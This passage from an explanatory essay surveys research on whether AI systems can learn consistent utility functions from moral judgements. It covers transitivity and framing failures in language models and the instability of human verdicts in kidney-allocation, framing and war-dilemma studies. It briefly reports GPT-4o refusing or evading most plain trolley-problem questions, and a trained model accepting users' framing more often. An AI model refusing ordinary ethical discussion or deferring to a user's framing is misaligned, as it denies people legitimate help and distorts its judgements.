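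Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit shows coherent values. They took 100 outcomes, mostly from the same list, and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For instance, the quality of a generator could range from poor to excellent. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often.

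On average, only 59.5% of the models' curves passed this test. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The failures resemble the ETHICS function's mistake about prize money, in that the model picks the improved version over the original, but the improved version can do worse than the original against a third outcome.

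The test is strict, since a drop from 10 wins out of 20 to 9 counts as a failure. Most curves did rise overall. This helps reconcile the two sets of results, because a utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still get small improvements wrong.

Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear benefit from scale. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 at every size but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

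A language model could also act as the learned function, by estimating how much a particular person would value something. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models this way on offers with prices. No model's numerical answers all fitted a single utility function, and different kinds of question sometimes led to opposite conclusions about which offer the person preferred. The offers did not involve morality, so the models might be more or less consistent on moral cases.

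### Moral trade-offs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation was a one-sentence description of wrongdoing that violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

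In 36 of the 60 sets, the violations could be put in a single ranking such that the model favoured the higher-ranked one at least half the time in every pair. If coin tosses decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. With the threshold raised to 90%, only 8 sets fitted, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping which situation came first also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

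When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets. For example, suppose that with one order of presentation a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 40%, which is a cycle. With the other order, it picks them 40%, 70% and 90% of the time, which gives the ranking B, A, C. The averages are 65%, 80% and 65%, so the model seems to rank the options A, B, C, although it did so with neither order. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the two orders, which may account for some of the coherence they found.

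Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, and they ran their queries between January and April 2026. Their results may not hold for later models or for models that reason before answering.

Alternatively, a model may have several rankings and use a different one each time. If it used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though every ranking is transitive. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven open-weight models. Using 50 characters from the Moral Machine, they asked each model which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would sacrifice the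 old woman before the athlete.

In nearly every case, the violations were larger than a single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the Moral Machine questions, the fitted mixture had the equivalent of almost four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

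Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea. A mixture of transitive rankings, with no extra allowance for noise, fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. It fitted four of the five models after averaging, so pooling may make the explanation look better than it is.

### The same dilemma in different words

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four older OpenAI models on the switch and footbridge cases in four wordings. When the prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. It answered yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, and 100% of the time when the prompt described the case in full but kept the "Should I" question.

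GPT-4o rarely said no to the first wording either, so this is not a true reversal. In 69% of its replies it refused or gave no clear answer, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that reacts to requests for advice. A utility function fitted only to the yes and no answers would not capture this. With the same prompt and model version, the rate had been 30% nine days earlier.

The footbridge results are harder to explain by refusals. GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing the stranger at most 7% of the time in three of the wordings, but 92% of the time when asked whether it was permissible. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. But using both as evidence about the same ranking would give the learned function opposite signals.

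*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a contradiction rate of 78%. The researchers tested three small open models on four scenarios, each with three prompts that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to character. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or possible, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers of the same kind.

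The 78% is 7 of 9 pairs of answers that conflicted, all from the prompts about duty in a single scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia whose husband has died. Across all scenarios and kinds of prompt, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Some of those conflicts are also debatable. One prompt asks whether lying to the mother is right, and another asks whether telling her the truth is right. In one pair of answers that the researchers count as inconsistent, the first verdict depends on motivations and consequences, while the second depends on weighing honesty against harm. Many people would give both answers in the same conversation without noticing any contradiction.

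Training a model to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make its verdicts better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model rewarded during training for the quality of its moral arguments. It committed to verdicts more readily and changed them less when the options were reordered. It also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables.

### From "is" to "ought"

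Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object to fitted utilities on the grounds that facts about people don't show what a machine ought to do. This objection would apply even to a function that predicted every verdict perfectly. It goes back to David Hume, who pointed out in 1739 that statements about what is differ in kind from statements about what ought to be.

Delphi is a language model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it handled small changes of context better than the ETHICS models did. But critics complained that its training data came from a narrow range of people, and that its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgement when it represented only that data.

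Hendrycks and colleagues cite Hume themselves, and they describe ETHICS as a way to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge". On this view, a high score shows that a model knows what people consider wrong, which is useful whether or not people are right. A system that can't tell that a plan would horrify its users is dangerous under almost any moral theory. But the paper also suggests that such models could steer chatbots or help other systems select good actions. The function would then influence what a system does, so its developers would need some reason to think its verdicts are worth following.

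A defender can justify following people's judgements with a separate moral premise, for example that a powerful system ought to respect the judgements of the people it affects. The data then only have to show what those judgements are, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". But the defender has to defend the premise on moral grounds and specify whose judgements count and under what conditions. The premise also doesn't settle what the system should do when the judgements conflict, as they do when they form a cycle.

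## Do people give the same moral verdict twice?

A single case can give a learner contradictory verdicts. If someone gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday, a function that matched both answers would need u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(A). Most surveys can't detect such reversals because each question appears only once.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The dilemmas included the footbridge case, a switch that would divert leaking gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, and a surgeon who could kill a patient for the organs. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed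 the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

About half of the ratings changed, by two points on average. Many changed only in degree, but 14% of the verdicts crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The reversal rate was 8% for the surgeon and 20% for the gas leak. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, though few reversed more than two.

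Verdicts on trolley-style cases don't seem unusually stable or unstable. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

The reversals would be less worrying if people had changed their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked this by inviting everyone back for a third round, in which 241 people gave usable answers. A change made for a good reason should usually last, but the odds of a reversal in the third round were nearly five times higher if the person had already reversed between the first two. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals.

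### Close calls between kidney patients

In sacrificial dilemmas, people judge whether somebody should act, while in value learning they usually choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between kidney patients, and the same six comparisons appeared in every session. Three of the six were easy and three were meant to be controversial.

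The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less on easy cases and 12% to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 14% of verdicts that flipped in the sacrificial dilemmas. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

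Carelessness explains little of this. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one case compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers.

Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that the closer two patients' scores were, the more often the person switched between them. Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, so they could choose differently on different days without changing their view.

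This complicates learning a person's weights, which requires close calls. Active learning programs that look for near-ties will therefore tend to ask the questions that people answer least consistently.

Instability can also produce cycles in the answers of someone whose underlying preferences have none. Suppose someone has a transitive ranking of three patients but departs from it at random in 14% of comparisons. If we ask about each pair once, their answers will form a cycle about 12% of the time.

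### A larger kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 comparisons. The patients differed in eight features: dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

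Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. In one of the two easiest, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B was ahead on the other seven features. In a harder one, A didn't drink and had no criminal record, B had three dependents and a normal weight, and they were equal on everything else. In the two comparisons with the most trade-offs, each patient was ahead on four features.

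People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were clearly more stable on the two easiest cases than on the other four. The highest possible figure is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average only about 38% over ten presentations, because whichever patient they chose more often counts as their usual answer. So 20% is about half what guessing would produce.

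Keswani and colleagues call this response instability. They also measured model instability, which is how much a person's way of weighing the features changes between sessions. For each person, they fitted a separate model to the 60 answers from each session, used the models to predict 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how often the predictions matched beyond chance. If two models' predictions match on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6, because the match rate is 0.3 above chance out of a possible 0.5. Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

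A person can be unstable in one way and not the other. Someone with fixed weights may still waver on close calls. Someone else may start to care twice as much about waiting time and still give the same answers to all six repeated cases, if none of them turns on it. The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
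| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Some model instability comes from the fitting, since 60 answers can't determine eight weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating participants who followed a fixed list of rules. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of all possible comparisons, compared with 80% for real participants. So roughly half of the disagreement between models would have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent.

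Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict answers they had held back. When they fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network to each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the Bradley-Terry model in all four groups.

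Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong one time in five. But for the least stable group, models trained on one session usually predicted later sessions less accurately as more time passed. Random wavering would cause about the same number of errors in each later session, so some of these people's priorities had probably shifted.

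### The same case in different words

A verdict can also change within minutes if the wording changes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1981, using a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% favoured A. Another group chose between program C, under which 400 people would die, and program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C has the same result as A, but only 22% favoured it.

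If a learner pooled two equally large groups, 47% of the answers would favour the certain option. The learner would then model people as almost indifferent, even though each group had a clear preference.

Each participant saw only one version, so we can't tell exactly how many would have switched. If the groups were alike, at least half would have. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such designs can't accurately measure how much framing affects moral judgements. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people.

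*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 109 articles with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options in both positive terms, such as lives saved, and negative terms, such as lives lost. In studies that showed each version to a different group, the groups' ratings differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. With a difference of that size, a random person from the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect.

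Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22, or about 56% in the same comparison. The original disease result corresponds to about 1.2, so it is a poor guide to the effect's typical size.

Some philosophers reply that the two descriptions don't convey the same information. For example, "200 people will be saved" may suggest that others could survive too, whereas "400 people will die" makes further survivors seem less likely. If participants read the descriptions this way, their verdicts are about different outcomes and don't conflict. The learner would still go wrong, though, because it would represent both descriptions with the same features.

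The order of the questions also matters. People who judge the footbridge case first tend to be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley in the switch case, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers' expertise doesn't seem to reduce such effects. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeated the footbridge dilemma with 179 people while raising and lowering the number of lives saved. Most gave the same verdict throughout. The other 24.6% either changed their verdict at some threshold or gave verdicts that depended on which numbers they had already seen. Only the second pattern is a problem for a utility function, because someone can consistently hold that pushing the stranger is wrong to save five people and right to save a thousand.

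*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, showed in six studies with 719 participants that which of two actions people treat as morally better can depend on how they are asked. Pooling ratings and choices may therefore add contradictions that neither set of answers contains on its own.

### Absent, constructed and settled preferences

One explanation for all this is that people often have no ready-made verdict to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They distinguish three conditions that a rater may be in:

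- The preference is absent. The rater has no view, and answers only because someone asked.
- The rater constructs a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind, and may construct a different one next time.
- The preference is settled. It existed before the question, and it survives changes of time and wording.

They add a category for errors of measurement, such as misreading the task.

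In a dataset called PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a rater gave the same exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as an absent preference, because a routine greeting gives people little to have a view about. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

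The researchers judged that preferences were absent in 25 of the 44 cases and constructed in 14. They attributed four others to measurement error and one to a genuine view that had not yet become firm. Since the sample contained only conflicting scores, these figures don't show how common settled preferences are. The researchers also had to infer what the rater was thinking from the content of the exchange.

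People in the kidney studies seem more likely to have constructed a view when asked than to have had no view at all. They almost never changed their answers on easy cases, and they spent longer on the answers that broke their usual pattern. Constructed views still carry some information. If someone picks the patient with the longer wait in 75% of contexts, that is evidence of a weak preference for rewarding patience. A learner should give constructed views less weight than settled ones, and should ignore answers with no view behind them.

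Excluding inconsistent raters can change the verdicts a learner is trained on. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests as more harmful by an average of 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

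So the inconsistent answers differed from the others on average and were not just random scatter. But the new labels were not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing or downweighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

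### Learning or fatigue?

A defender of learning from moral judgements can reply that people should change some of their verdicts. Judging many cases may teach them what they care about, which would make their later answers better evidence than their earlier ones.

In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then had a chance to answer again. At first, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. In the second round, they narrowed the gap in 63% of those pairs and closed it completely in 46%.

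Some of the gaps would have narrowed by chance, but *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that the average inconsistency score fell by 38% among people who saw the two cases side by side, compared with 23% among those who saw them separately again. This suggests that many of the first answers were mistakes by people's own standards. It doesn't show that the second answers were morally better, because a person can close the gap by changing either rating.

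In the kidney study, the people most likely to have been learning are those who came to base their judgements on fewer features. They may have worked out what matters to them or been saving effort.

Two participants might start out weighing waiting time, dependents and years of life gained, but by the fifth session always choose whoever has waited longest. One has decided, after more than 200 cases, that the queue is the only fair rule. The other is bored and uses the rule to finish quickly. If their answers are the same in every session, any program given only those answers will fit the same function to both, even though it should learn from the first person's late answers and the second person's early ones.

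Participants had about two days between sessions, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off, and a change that lasted probably had another cause. But a bored participant can use the same shortcut in each session, and the resulting answers would look the same as answers based on a lasting conviction.

At the end of the fifth session, participants also scored how much each feature had influenced their choices. Those who gave stable answers reported relying on more features than their choices suggested. This counts slightly in favour of the shortcut, since someone who had concluded that only the queue matters would presumably have said so. But asking for a score for every feature may encourage people to spread their scores around.

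Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner needs people's reasons as well as their choices. But people can be wrong about their reasons too. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, some participants said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a case, even though none of their ratings had changed.

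## Do people's moral trade-offs follow a consistent ranking?

People who change some of their answers from one day to the next could still rank outcomes consistently within a single sitting. The strongest evidence that many people are consistent in this way comes from *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), in which Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 adults in the United States how a country should end an imaginary war.

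In a hypothetical war, country A is certain to defeat country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies, with about six fewer soldiers dying for every four civilians killed. Unlike in trolley cases, people could choose a compromise between the two extremes.

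Each participant answered 21 scenarios like this one in random order, choosing the option that felt morally right. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Participants answered the same scenarios again under a second framing, which changed one fact about the war. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the second, 845 participants were told that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 were told that the soldiers had volunteered. Whether people consented to a war may affect how much harm it is fair for them to bear, so the framings differed in more than wording.

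### Testing a series of choices

The researchers checked the answers with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether a series of choices could have come from maximising one well-behaved utility function. "Well-behaved" here mainly means that saving more people from one group is always better if no fewer are saved from the other. The test needs some assumption like this because a person who was indifferent between all outcomes could make any choices without contradiction.

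We can write each option as (c, s), where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. The test draws three kinds of inference:

- If someone chooses an option, they rank it at least as high as everything else on the menu.
- If one option saves more people from one group and no fewer from the other, it ranks strictly higher.
- Rankings from different menus combine into chains, by transitivity.

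Someone violates GARP if these inferences rank x at least as high as y, and also rank y strictly above x.

For example, suppose the menu follows the line s = 6 − 1.5c. Rounded to the nearest million, the options are (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 6). A participant chooses (0, 6), which sacrifices all the civilians. Since (2, 3) was available, (0, 6) must be at least as good as (2, 3). And (2, 3) is better than (2, 0), so (0, 6) ranks above (2, 0).

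The next menu follows s = 7 − 3.5c, with the options (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7). The participant chooses (2, 0) over (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6), so (2, 0) ranks above (0, 6). The two choices contradict each other, although neither menu contained both options. The participant was willing to sacrifice 4 million civilians when each death saved 1.5 soldiers, but wouldn't sacrifice any when each death would have saved 3.5.

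One odd choice may produce several violations, because chains can run through many menus. Guzmán and colleagues counted every contradictory pair, and a participant could commit up to 152 violations across the 21 scenarios.

### Most people passed

In the baseline framing, 71% of participants never violated GARP. The figures for the other two framings were 77% and 78%. The researchers compared these results with simulated participants:

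| Baseline framing | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: same average response to the numbers, but no ranking | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

The 71% includes people who satisfy GARP automatically because they always spare every civilian or always sacrifice every civilian. In all 42 scenarios, 367 participants gave the same extreme answer. People who compromised, meaning they chose an intermediate option under at least one framing, are a better test. They also made up 71% of the sample, and in each framing most of them had no violations. They rarely seem to have compromised by accident, since 85% of those who compromised within a framing did so at least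 three times.

The table also shows that 39% of the simulated participants who made one random mistake had no GARP violations. A person with no violations may therefore still give an occasional unstable answer, like those in the kidney studies.

### How consent changed the weights

To see how people valued the two groups, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers under each framing:

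v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ).

Here α is the weight on civilians, between 0 and 1, and σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. The estimates of σ were all close to 2. If we set it to exactly 2, the function simplifies to

v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1−α)s).

Because of the square roots, each extra million people saved from one group adds less utility than the million before, so the function favours saving some of each group.

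The weight on civilians depended on who had consented to the war. The last two columns below show what the fitted functions recommend when 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians are at risk, if any mixture is possible:

| Framing | Weight on civilians (α) | Civilians sacrificed | Soldiers saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 2.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
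| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

If equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, one more civilian is worth about as much as one more soldier at a weight of 0.49, about 1.25 soldiers at 0.61, and about two at 0.80.

These functions describe an average, which may not match anyone's view. If half the participants sacrificed every civilian and half sacrificed none, the average would look like a compromise. But the individual answers also changed in a sensible direction. In 69% of cases, a participant never let more civilians die when those civilians had opposed the war than when they had supported it, or more soldiers die when they were conscripts than when they were volunteers. Fewer than 1% of simulated participants who responded only to the numbers did as well.

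Seventy-eight percent of participants changed at least one answer between framings, and almost half of those who did had no consistency violations under either framing. So a person's ranking can be consistent within each situation but differ between situations.

A learner that ignores the situation will find contradictions that aren't there. Suppose the civilians had supported the war in the first menu of the worked example and opposed it in the second. The same two choices would then be easy to defend. But a learner that recorded only the numbers of civilians and soldiers would treat the choices as a GARP violation, and would estimate a weight for civilians that was wrong in both situations.

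The remedy is to make consent an input to the function. In this experiment the change would be small, since σ stayed roughly constant and only α had to vary. Other contexts may need more complicated adjustments, and each one requires more data.

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) argues that preferences defined only over outcomes can't account for several regularities in experiments with economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another. People give more if the instructions include a moral reminder, even though the payoffs are the same.

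A function with the reminder as an input would predict giving better. But a reminder differs from consent: most people would say that a soldier's having volunteered is a reason to treat the soldier differently, while few would say that a sentence in the instructions changes how much the other player deserves. We can't distinguish the two by predictive accuracy, so someone has to decide which parts of the context are morally relevant and which are influences that the system should ignore.

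### The dispute with the dual-process theory

Guzmán and colleagues explain their results with a "moral trade-off system" in the mind. One part assigns weights to the competing values and builds a temporary function that ranks possible solutions by how right they feel. Another identifies the available solutions, and a third picks the one that ranks highest. People are aware of the resulting judgement but not of the calculation.

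A well-known rival account, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, holds that an automatic emotional response makes it feel wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge, while controlled reasoning about harms and benefits favours pushing. *On the Wrong Track* points out that the theory makes separate claims about the sources of duty-based and utilitarian judgements, and that either claim could be true without the other.

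Fiery Cushman and Greene went further in a paper on moral dilemmas, suggesting that the emotional response works as an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against other considerations as they would ordinary preferences. They called the idea speculative and asked for tests. If it were right, people facing the war dilemma should spare all the civilians or sacrifice all of them, and compromise only by mistake. Most participants compromised, and most of those did so repeatedly.

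Greene (2023) replied in a letter to the journal that had published the study, arguing mainly that the dual-process theory leaves room for compromises. The letter also cited earlier work with Amitai Shenhav, which proposed that the brain integrates emotional aversion with an assessment of costs and benefits. Greene had described something similar in a talk years before. According to APS's *Convention Coverage*, he said that when people consider both their emotional response and a utilitarian calculation, the processing takes place in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in assessing risk and making decisions.

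*Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), by the researchers behind the war dilemma, argues that Greene missed their central point. A theory must explain why people's compromises fit a single ranking, and it can allow compromises without predicting that they will. The reply accepts that a dual process could respond to the number of lives at stake, but in the researchers' simulations, responding to the numbers alone produced a median of 45 violations.

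The original paper had also simulated people who normally gave consistent extreme answers and compromised only by accident. Staying consistent is hardest for people who make six or seven compromises. In that group, 90% of real participants had seven or fewer violations in the baseline framing, compared with 27% of simulated ones.

This is strong evidence against an absolute ban on harming civilians, at least for most participants, but weaker evidence against Greene's broader theory. Emotion could determine how much weight civilians get, reasoning could count the lives, and a further step could combine the two into a ranking. Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's theory doesn't specify such a step, but adding one wouldn't contradict his claim that two processes supply the inputs. Greene relies on a different kind of evidence for that claim. For example, Michael Koenigs and colleagues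 found in 2007 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were far more likely to make utilitarian judgements. Other psychologists still dispute the evidence for two processes, as in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*.

Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning can't explain consistent compromises. The scenarios contain 29 different solutions, so a participant who checked each answer against all the earlier ones could have to remember up to 435 comparisons. They conclude that participants relying on reasoning could be sure of avoiding violations only by giving the same extreme answer every time.

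That conclusion is too strong, because a simple rule can also produce consistent choices. Suppose someone always picks the option that comes closest to killing equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, and breaks ties by sacrificing fewer civilians. This person would compromise in 14 of the 15 scenarios that allow it and would never violate GARP, without remembering any earlier answer. Such a rule can't be the whole explanation, since it ignores who consented to the war, and most participants changed their answers depending on who did. But some people may have used a separate rule for each framing.

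A program that learns from people's answers can predict more answers of the same kind without identifying which psychological theory is right. The theory would matter in new cases, where someone who weighs lives and someone who follows a rule about equal numbers could disagree.

### How far does the result extend?

The experiment took about 15 minutes, or little more than 20 seconds per answer, and nobody repeated it weeks later. According to Guzmán and colleagues' theory, the mind builds a function for the situation at hand and then discards it or lets it fade, so the same person might build a different one the following week. Consistency within a session is compatible with the changes between sessions that other researchers found in judgements about kidney patients.

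The menus also had only two to seven options, which covered a narrow range. Of two people who refused to sacrifice any civilians to save seven times as many soldiers, one might agree at a ratio of a thousand to one and the other might refuse at any ratio. Both would be perfectly consistent in this experiment. A system would need to distinguish between them before making a decision with much higher stakes.

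The results also depend on what counts as the same outcome. The test counts how many of the people at risk are saved, but the number at risk varies between scenarios. Suppose 4 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk, and a participant chooses 2 million deaths in each group over 3 million soldier deaths and 1 million civilian deaths. With 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at risk, the same participant chooses 4 million soldier deaths and 1 million civilian deaths over no soldier deaths and 2 million civilian deaths.

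The answers (1, 2) and (1, 3) don't conflict when outcomes are measured in lives saved, but they do when outcomes are measured in deaths. The first choice implies that 2 million deaths in each group are better than 1 million civilian and 4 million soldier deaths, and the second implies the reverse. Answers that passed the test would therefore be contradictory in a system that scored futures by who dies. We can't tell from the published violation counts how often this happened.

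There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. A conference poster, *Rational moral intuitions* (Barbato, Cosmides and colleagues, 2017), describes the same experiment with 1,746 people, so it is probably an earlier analysis of the same data. In the poster, 49% of people had no violations when the soldiers were conscripts and 64% had none when they were volunteers. In the later paper, over 70% had none in both cases. If the data are the same, the share of people with no violations depends a good deal on how researchers count them, although both versions found people far more consistent than chance.

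Economists have used GARP on other choices with a moral side. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller applied it to people dividing money between themselves and others, and found that most were consistent. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied a version of it to 39 language models. In each of 161 rounds, each model chose from 100 combinations of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The combinations changed from round to round.

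No model satisfied GARP exactly, perhaps partly because the combinations were chosen at random and could leave out a model's preferred answer. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random responders. About two would have reached that level by chance, so the result is some evidence of structure, but much less than in the war dilemma. The models are also several generations old.

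The best evidence against consistent moral trade-offs comes from experiments with decoys. In *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024), 51 students chose between plans for rescuing people after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan, the decoy, was either clearly worse than A, with a 40% chance of saving 22 people, or clearly worse than B, with a 25% chance of saving 33.

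If each plan has a fixed utility, adding a decoy plan, one that nobody should want, can't change whether plan A is better than plan B. Most students chose consistently. But when students switched between A and B with decoys like these, 84% of the switches were to the plan that was clearly better than the decoy, whereas random wavering would give about 50%. Hao and Lewis also found reversals in scenarios with less numerical information, though the size of the effect varied.

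The two rescue plans save almost the same number of people on average (10 and 9.9), so many students may have been close to indifferent. A utility function could describe their clear preferences well and still be wrong about choices between nearly equal options. The war dilemma couldn't have shown this effect, because none of its menus included an option clearly worse than another.

Finally, the war dilemma involves only one trade-off, between civilian lives and soldiers' lives, and every intermediate or utilitarian answer requires the same kind of act, bombing civilians to end a war. People who make this trade-off consistently might still judge the switch and footbridge cases differently.

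## Can a ranking of outcomes reproduce verdicts about acts?

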